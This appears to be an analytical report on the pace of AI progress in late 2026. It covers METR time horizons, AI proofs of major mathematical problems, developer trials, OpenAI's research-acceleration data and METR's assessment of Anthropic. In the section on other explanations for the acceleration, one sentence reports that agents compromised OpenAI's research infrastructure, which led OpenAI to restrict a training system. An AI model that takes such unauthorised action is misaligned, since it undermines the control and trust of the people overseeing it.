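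The flat stretch mainly affects the history of the trend, because it changes the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4, and the leading models passed that range long ago. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted ability directly, without converting it into human time, the result looked almost the same as METR's graph. The graph may therefore accurately show how fast AI is improving at software tasks, even if "hours" is a poor name for its units. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty could have another flat or steep stretch on tasks longer than the present ones.

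### What a 50% success rate means at work

A manager can't always hand a model jobs as long as its time horizon. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more, especially when mistakes are costly and hard to spot. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

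A model with a 50% success rate mostly succeeds every time on some tasks and fails every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that when the same model repeated the same task, all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Kelly and colleagues found the same pattern on easy questions. Retrying a failed task will therefore rarely help, but a firm can learn from experience which tasks it can safely delegate.

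METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Its first report listed the main differences, which Witkin quotes to criticize it. A program can score every task, no task involves interacting with another agent, few tasks limit the resources the model can use, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, and the environment changes only when the model changes it. METR also rated its tasks for this "messiness", and no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. It is more sobering, but it comes from models with horizons of about an hour or less, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

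Kwa gives a reason to expect tidy tasks to overstate AI's performance on real work. AI companies already train their models heavily on verifiable tasks, so METR would have to write more realistic tasks than the companies do to avoid the overestimate, and he considers that hard. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that horizons measured on real work inside AI companies are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's graph.

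The measure has a mixed record outside software. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw poorly. For some kinds of work, the time a human needs hardly predicts whether AI will succeed. Even in freelance programming, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often its models completed it, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. Nguyen and Fithian cite similar results for video understanding, and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested in 2026. Knowing how long a marketing manager's tasks take is therefore not enough to forecast from METR's graph when AI will do them.

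Longer horizons are also harder to interpret. Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It might mean that AI could complete a three-year project with a manager's normal feedback, or that it could do so with no help. We can't tell from METR's suite, because it had no tasks in which a model talks to a person along the way, although a graduate's job consists largely of such exchanges.

### Tasks that call for judgement

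METR's update of November 2026 partly answers these objections. Kinniment and colleagues gave models longer tasks with checkable answers, as well as work whose quality only people can assess. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They did worse at judgement tasks but were improving at those too.

In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, which is work METR's own researchers do, and METR's staff graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that the staff considered none of them useful. METR's own grades, which Faisal quotes, are more favourable. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". The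 grades are better evidence than the summary because they come from the people who marked the designs and allow a comparison over time.

Another task asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did so less well than people. METR probably used the benchmark Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), on which METR (2026) had tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Todd (2026) explains in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that LMCA measures how closely a model's scores agree with experts' scores for more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Because the experts' opinions serve as the correct answers, a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks where it disagreed with them. The benchmark can therefore show AI catching up with expert judgement but not overtaking it.

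Todd thinks people who see judgement as a lasting barrier for AI mistake a lower level of skill for slow improvement. LMCA scores have climbed steadily for three years. He also thinks results can be more or less verifiable, and that the usual training methods still work, only more slowly, when results are slow to check. His example is a benchmark of research taste in which a model designs experiments to find the best way of training another model for a given purpose. A model with better taste finds it with less computation, which is easy to measure even though taste itself sounds impossible to mark.

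This argument is convincing for choices whose results arrive within hours or days. It is weaker for choices like which research programme to fund, where the results may take years and may never show whether another choice would have been better. Todd himself concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, though probably still fast.

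METR's results don't show how much more slowly AI is improving at judgement tasks. The update contains only a few of them, and a doubling time can't be calculated from grades such as "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", as Faisal reports. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies only to graduate work that a program can mark, and no comparable figure exists for the rest.

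## Follow one field from exams to research: mathematics

Programs can check more of a mathematician's work than of almost any other graduate's, so if good exam results lead to good professional work in any field, they should do so in mathematics, and by late 2026 they had. AI reached the gold-medal standard in the leading school contest in July 2025. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in the subject.

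### From contest problems to open problems

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, some of the world's best school pupils write full proofs for six problems over two days. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. A year later two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced full marks, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (July 2026). Most mathematics graduates would probably score well below these teenagers.

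FrontierMath is a much harder benchmark from Epoch AI. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote the problems in its top level, Tier 4, which resemble those that come up in research and can take a specialist weeks to solve. Each has a definite answer that a program can check. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so the scores of OpenAI's own models call for some caution.

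Open problems largely remove that worry, because no model can have memorised an answer that nobody had found. AI began to solve well-known ones in 2026:

| Date | Result | Months since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, open for 80 years | 10 |
| July 2026 | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in algebra | 12 |
| August 2026 | Ten major problems in mathematics and computer science | 13 |
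| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow | 14 |
| October 2026 | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 15 |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 16 |

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, lists the May and September results. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* covers the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard disproved with Claude Fable 5 during the World Cup final. The August results came from OpenAI. One of them solved a problem that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime, as he writes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026).

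The interval between contests and research depends on which contest result you count from. The Erdős result came 10 months after the first gold-medal scores, and the Riemann hypothesis came 16 months after them. Counting from the first full marks, the Exponential Time Hypothesis took three months and Riemann took four. The Erdős result came two months before full marks and four months before FrontierMath saturated, so AI had started on research before it finished with exams.

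### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The logic problem 3-SAT is to decide whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Researchers had found faster algorithms, but the worst-case running time of each still grew like cⁿ for some number c greater than 1. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), no algorithm could bring c below some fixed number greater than 1. A stronger version, SETH, implied that as the number of variables allowed in each condition grows, no algorithm does much better than 2ⁿ.

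On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted ETH with an algorithm whose running time eventually grows more slowly than cⁿ for every c above 1. The result also refutes SETH. OpenAI published a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the previous ones. As Popular AI (2026) noted in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what its authors intend. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider checked this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the statement correctly expresses a weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH.

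Szeider also calculated that even the better of the new algorithm's two versions just searches exhaustively on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so the algorithm will not speed up any real computation. The refutation matters for theory because many published proofs that a problem is hard assume ETH or SETH. Those proofs no longer establish anything about the problem, although it may well still be hard. The refutation leaves open the larger question of whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

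People seem to have contributed little to the central idea. Anthropic posted its own refutation and reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. People did choose the question, which complexity theorists had already stated precisely. Others posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

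### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, but irregularly. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked their distribution to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He hypothesized that all these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. If he was right, a standard formula for the number of primes up to *x* is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. For example, there are about 2.2 quintillion primes up to 10²⁰, and the formula's error would be at most about 18 billion.

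Few people expected the proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In August 2026, an unreleased Claude model failed to resolve the hypothesis but proved a related result as a by-product, according to Anthropic. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* concluded that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. AI then proved a weaker version, as Quanta Magazine reported in October in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alpöge dates the final advances from October 6 to November 16, less than six weeks, and he announced the full proof on November 20. As late as July, forecasters on Metaculus had expected a solution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He adds that many of them had not updated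 their forecasts recently, so they probably expected a solution somewhat earlier than that, though not close to 2026.

Alpöge's proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They checked four things:

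1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people got the same output.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is that statement and no other. Two independent comparison tools agreed.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, confirmed it, and two of them come with proofs that they cannot accept a false argument.

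By Alpöge's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, he saw how to combine two very different ideas that worked in a simplified setting and steered Claude to the right analogue. Claude then "far outpaced" him, he said. Alpöge is a professional number theorist who also works for the company that makes Claude. The proof therefore shows what AI can do when an excellent mathematician chooses the direction, not that AI can replace one. Credit for the September result is harder to divide. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken on Navier–Stokes after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem, and OpenAI denied the allegations.

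### Why research followed so quickly

Checking matters most when a model usually fails. Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of proving a theorem on each attempt. In 5,000 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and the proof checker Lean can identify any successful attempt. Now suppose a reviewer replaces Lean and mistakenly approves 1% of wrong answers. The reviewer will approve about five right answers and 50 wrong ones, so an approved answer has only a 9% chance of being right. The model is equally able in both cases, but nobody can safely use its answers in the second.

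A company can also use the same check to train the model. It gives the model thousands of problems, lets it try each one many times, and adjusts it to make the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. If the checking is unreliable, this training also rewards answers that merely look right. Greenblatt's early 2026 explanation of fast progress on easily checked software applies even better to formal proofs, because proof checking is more reliable than software testing, which can miss faults.

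Mathematical problems also come fully stated. The Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that since the end of July, models have solved some difficult problems in response to a single request, including ones she had tried and failed to solve. The request consists roughly of the problem, suggested earlier results to build on, and an instruction to keep trying and produce a Lean certificate. Few employees could explain a task to a colleague so briefly. Goldberg also stresses that the models have taken in all of past mathematics, which no person could. Much of what an experienced nurse or sales manager knows has never been written down, so a model can't learn it in the same way.

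The Riemann proof shows how much depends on the checker. Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary prose, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians accepted the Lean version within a day. Management consulting has no equivalent of Lean for checking a report that people can't read.

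### Answers and understanding

On September 11, 2026, between the Navier–Stokes announcement and the refutation of ETH, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. In a declaration that Terence Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem usually meant inventing new methods, which others then simplified and taught until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that answers produced quickly and in bulk will cut this process short.

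In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn gives a practical version of the objection, arguing that people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so they ask the wrong questions. The same could happen in an office, where a correct answer to a badly chosen question may be useless.

Leading mathematicians disagree about the purpose of their subject. Gowers declined to sign the letter, and explains in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that some mathematicians, himself included, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to do so. Proofs and Prompts published two other replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one, Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind and so has a stake in the matter, points out that mathematicians have always used theorems they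 did not fully understand. In the other, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for publishing papers.

The results are valuable even before anyone understands the proofs. Number theorists have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Gary Miller's fast test for whether a number is prime, published in 1976, was guaranteed to be correct only if a generalised version of the hypothesis was true, and Alpöge's method proves that version too. People can also come to understand a proof later. Human experts had already worked through the quasi-Riemann proof when Quanta Magazine wrote about it. De Toffoli and Duede argue that an argument people can't follow isn't a proof, but that is a dispute about the word "proof", and the hypothesis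 is true either way.

The declaration is therefore weak evidence against a short timeline. Its signatories do not doubt what AI can do, and an employer who only needs the answer will not pay extra for insight. But it does identify a part of the job that remains after a proof has been certified in Lean. In a report that Tao quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026), Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects people to remain essential for finding promising questions, supplying key ideas and judging whether results are reliable. Anthropic's account of its ETH algorithm already makes the need for people to supply key ideas look doubtful.

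### Which graduate work resembles mathematics

Progress elsewhere should be about as fast where the task comes fully stated and a check is quick and reliable, and slower where either is missing:

| Task | Fully stated at the start? | Quick, reliable check? |
|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster without changing its output | Yes | Mostly: tests and a timer |
| Closing a month's accounts | Mostly | Mostly: many of the figures must agree |
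| Drafting a contract | Partly: clients leave priorities unsaid | Partly: some faults appear only in a dispute |
| Planning a patient's treatment | Partly: symptoms emerge through questions | Rarely: recovery takes time and has many causes |
| Choosing which research to fund | No | No: results take years |

Both the perfect scores in Mercor's accounting study and the weaker performance on METR's judgement tasks fit this pattern. Most graduate jobs include both kinds of task. A lawyer can quickly check that a cited case exists, but learns whether an argument persuades the judge only when it is too late to try another.

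Mathematicians' jobs also mix tasks that AI does well with tasks it does badly. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimated in October that AI made them about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it could often do in minutes what used to take hours. The rest of the work includes thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising the argument until it is clear, and AI was still bad at some of these steps. If AI did a share s of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, output would be multiplied by 1 / (1 − s), so a 50% gain corresponds to AI doing a third of the work, and five times the output would require it to do 80%.

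Slow progress on judgement might matter less if enough of the work of improving AI could be checked. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he counts improving AI among those things. Much of AI development does produce measurable results, such as how fast a model trains or what it scores. But those measurements don't settle which experiments are worth running, and repeating a large experiment 5,000 times costs more than making 5,000 attempts at a proof.

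## Look at AI's record in real software and AI research

Programmers took up AI earlier than most other graduates, and AI companies now use it to build better AI, so software and AI research have the longest record of AI use in actual jobs. Neither field has a checker as dependable as Lean. Automated tests, for example, can pass code that a team will later regret accepting. The usual measure of AI's effect on such work is *uplift*, how many times faster people work with AI than without it.

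### Trials with working programmers

People still cite METR's randomised trial from early 2025, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of about 0.84, but believed it had made them faster.

The best models of early 2025 had time horizons of about an hour, and developers who know a project well have less to gain from help. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed holds up better today than the 19% figure. If people can mistake a slowdown for a speedup, a survey that asks staff how much AI speeds them up is weak evidence.

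METR (2026) published the results of a follow-up in February. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the measured uplift at 1.04 to 1.2 on its blog, AI Futures. METR considers this too low because more developers than before refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI, and others held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered.

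A trial can miss a large speedup from AI if developers keep some of their tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take three hours without AI, and that AI cuts five of them to one hour and makes no difference to the rest. The ten tasks take 30 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, so the true speedup is 1.5 times. If the developer leaves out the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no speedup.

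Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made their recorded times unreliable. A developer who works on three tasks at once and finishes them all in three hours has spent an average of one hour on each, but timing each task from start to finish gives three hours per task. METR concluded that newer models speed developers up meaningfully, but that it can no longer use this kind of trial to measure by how much.

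### Whether a project would accept the code

SWE-bench is a benchmark in which a model repairs real faults in open-source projects, and each project's automated tests determine whether the repair succeeded. In a note published in March 2026, METR reported that maintainers, the people who decide what code a project accepts, would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. To account for inconsistency in their judgments, METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

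On that evidence, a model that passes the tests on 80% of faults would produce an acceptable repair for only about 40%. The comparison somewhat understates what the agents can do, because they could not revise their work after reading the maintainers' comments, as human contributors routinely do. An employer could let them, but the maintainer would have to spend time on it. The models are also old. Still, the study measures whether a maintainer would accept the repairs, which faster progress on the benchmark would not show, since a company can train a model to pass tests much more easily than to satisfy a maintainer.

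### What OpenAI measured among its own researchers

Chan, Padarath and colleagues argued in March that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research, because most test software engineering and few test the choice of research ideas. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), they asked companies to track what happens at work instead, such as how researchers spend their time. OpenAI has since published two reports of this kind, both titled *Research acceleration*, on September 6 and November 18, 2026.

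The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results of the November report. They cover tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated to agents, and count a task as a success only if nobody had to step in:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates vary widely with the type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

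For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier rather than human graders to judge whether each task had succeeded. It sorted tasks by how long a person would take, which it estimated rather than timed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That probably removed many judgement tasks, so the success rates mostly describe work with a result that a person, or at least another model, could check.

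The rates also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and 25% of coding tasks. If the checks go from 10% of delegated work to 39%, overall success rises from 30% to 46% even though the agents have not improved. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI reported in September that monitoring training runs was among the uses that had grown most. The mix can also shift in a way that lowers the success rate, because researchers who come to trust agents give them harder work. OpenAI reported more delegation of high-level and long tasks too. It accepts that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to the increase from 23% to 46%.

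For the same reason, 46% doesn't measure the share of all two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents can do. Researchers presumably keep some tasks because they expect an agent to fail at them, which makes 46% too high an estimate of that share. But trying an agent takes little effort, so researchers may also have delegated some tasks they thought it would probably fail, which would lower the figure.

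OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may need. In OpenAI's own data for the preceding months, even among successful tasks of four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in more than half. The announcement is defensible, since a human intern who needed that much help would still be an intern, but the system it describes assists researchers and doesn't replace them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

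Even so, researchers use the agents heavily. The median researcher's use was worth over $600 a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in August and 5.7 by October. These figures measure effort rather than results, so they include work that made no progress.

### Naam's case that the charts are wrong

Naam compares OpenAI's data with METR's time horizons. He also uses figures from the model card (the technical description that a company publishes with a model) of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which give a similar view of how AI performs inside Google. For each company, he estimates from the models' ECI scores how long their horizon should be on METR's scale, and divides by the horizon found in actual work. All his comparisons are at 80% success:

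| Source of the expected horizon | Times OpenAI's actual horizon | Times Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of the same models | 33 | 41 |
| ECI scores of the leading models on September 1 | 133 | 177 |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress | 111 | 114 |

The expected horizon in the middle row is 26.7 hours, so the actual horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. By this estimate, a researcher who wants work done correctly four times out of five can delegate only tasks that would take a person about ten minutes.

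The two success rates for October allow a rough check. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours (the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale), reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's 12. The same calculation for March shows how fast the horizons grew:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
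| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are far from the data and very uncertain. But they are consistent with Naam's other main claim, that the gap at 80% is widening because reliability at OpenAI has improved much more slowly than forecasters expected. At 50% success, growth inside OpenAI was not much slower than METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Agents became able to do longer tasks some of the time, but they did not become much more reliable on short ones.

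Naam discusses three objections from critics in an addendum. One of them, that the ECI may be the wrong index for the purpose, has some merit. METR's own longest estimate in November was 27 hours at *50%* success, whereas Naam's conversion gives September's leading models almost the same length at 80%. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio still held, 27 hours at 50% would mean about two hours at 80%, which is ten times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The 50% horizons, 27 hours and 2.2 hours, differ by a factor of 12. The gap between METR's tasks and work at OpenAI therefore looks roughly tenfold, and the rest of Naam's gap seems to come from converting ECI scores into hours.

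Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible, such as finding a bug that isn't there or making a bad idea work. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them. If a quarter of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, agents would have succeeded at 61% and 47% of the possible ones in the two ranges, and the 80% horizon would be about an hour instead of 16 minutes. So even a large share of impossible tasks would explain a factor of three or four, not 33.

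The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies Naam studied. Anthropic has published less of this kind of data, which Naam calls irresponsible. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic does report that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Without the lengths of those tasks, nobody can compare the 76% with OpenAI's 46%. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a six-month lead would make Anthropic's horizons only about three times as long as the other companies'.

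Even a tenfold gap can be closed only with generous assumptions about both impossible tasks and Anthropic's lead. METR's horizons are therefore a poor guide to how long a task an employer can safely hand to an AI, as METR's own researchers had warned. But if the gap stays tenfold, it amounts to only 3.3 doublings, or about a year at METR's rate. Naam's evidence that reliability grows slowly is thus a stronger argument against a short timeline than the size of the gap.

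### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Whereas OpenAI counted finished tasks, METR tried to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research as a whole. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the hours of roughly two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen people there and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

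METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, which includes models that Anthropic had not released. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the recent rate, Anthropic's models would make as much progress in one year as they previously made in nearly two.

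Other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which the company had given earlier, to 1.9. All these ratios treat points on the index as equal amounts of ability, which is open to the same objection as it was for the ECI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

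METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the explanation, but it thinks other causes probably mattered when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not necessarily settle the matter.

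METR also disclosed some pressures on its own judgement. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It still criticised Anthropic in a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

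### Other explanations for the acceleration

In a November post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic might simply have benefited a year later than OpenAI from training models to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The leading ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when companies started this kind of training, and almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount, but only from late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, which were too weak at the time.

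METR agrees that other causes probably helped start the acceleration, so the disagreement is mainly about why progress has stayed fast. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, without much help from agents, so a lasting increase is not by itself evidence that AI is the cause. METR has further reasons for crediting AI, but Anthropic redacted them.

A one-off jump might also explain part of the steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that the data in METR's chart fitted well with a single jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That jump would come from building a bigger model, so it would be weak evidence of how fast Anthropic will improve the next one.

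OpenAI's record also gives reason to doubt that AI nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI should then show a large effect too, because its models are not far behind. OpenAI's data show that its use of agents grew about tenfold from July to November and that lines of code rose similarly steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. That looks like a bottleneck, probably in computing power, which every experiment uses. Progress could still have sped up, because researchers with more help might choose or design better experiments without running more of them. The summer was also unusual for OpenAI, because in July it shut down and then restricted a training system after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

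Given the rival explanations, 1.9 seems to be in the upper part of the plausible range for AI's contribution rather than the middle. A contribution of zero is still implausible, because several independent signs point to some acceleration, including Anthropic's public scores, METR's developer follow-up and OpenAI's rising success rates.

### How agents can fail so often while research speeds up

An agent that fails at half its tasks can still save a researcher time, because a failure wastes much less time than a success saves. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the researcher redoes every failure from scratch, as in the GDPval calculation, the uplift is 1.13 at March's 23% success rate and 1.54 at October's 46%.

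Counting only unaided successes also understates the benefit. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent halfway through a six-hour task has gained several hours, but the task does not count towards the 35%. Researchers also spend much of their day on small problems that fit within even a 12-minute horizon. At OpenAI, attendance fell at the sessions where staff help researchers with experiments that won't run, and one team stopped holding them.

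But faster researchers do not speed up AI progress by the same factor. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code in spring 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. METR (2026) estimated the gain if the code were as good as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model gives a productivity uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83 times, because the rest of their work has not become faster.

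Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra treats labour and computing power for experiments as equally important, so that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the square root of researchers' uplift. Better algorithms are in turn only part of the progress, and the growth of training computation supplies the rest. If each used to supply half, as in Aschenbrenner's estimates, and only the algorithms speed up, an uplift of U makes overall progress (1 + √U) / 2 times as fast:

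| Researchers' uplift | Overall progress, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 2.2 |

Modest acceleration is therefore consistent with agents that often fail. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers requires an uplift of a little over three, or less if AI is responsible for only 80% of it. The headline figure of 1.9 requires an uplift of about eight. Cotra thinks the requirement today may be closer to ten, because the easiest improvements come first and each new one takes more work.

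An uplift of eight is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's data. If people have to redo whatever agents fail at, the uplift can't exceed one divided by the failure rate, however fast the agents are. At a 46% success rate, the limit is 1.85, and an uplift of eight requires success on at least 87.5% of the work. Researchers can exceed the limit somewhat by rescuing failed attempts instead of starting again, or by dropping tasks that weren't worth redoing. If that doesn't explain the gap, either Anthropic's agents do much better than OpenAI's, or AI has contributed less to the acceleration than METR thinks.

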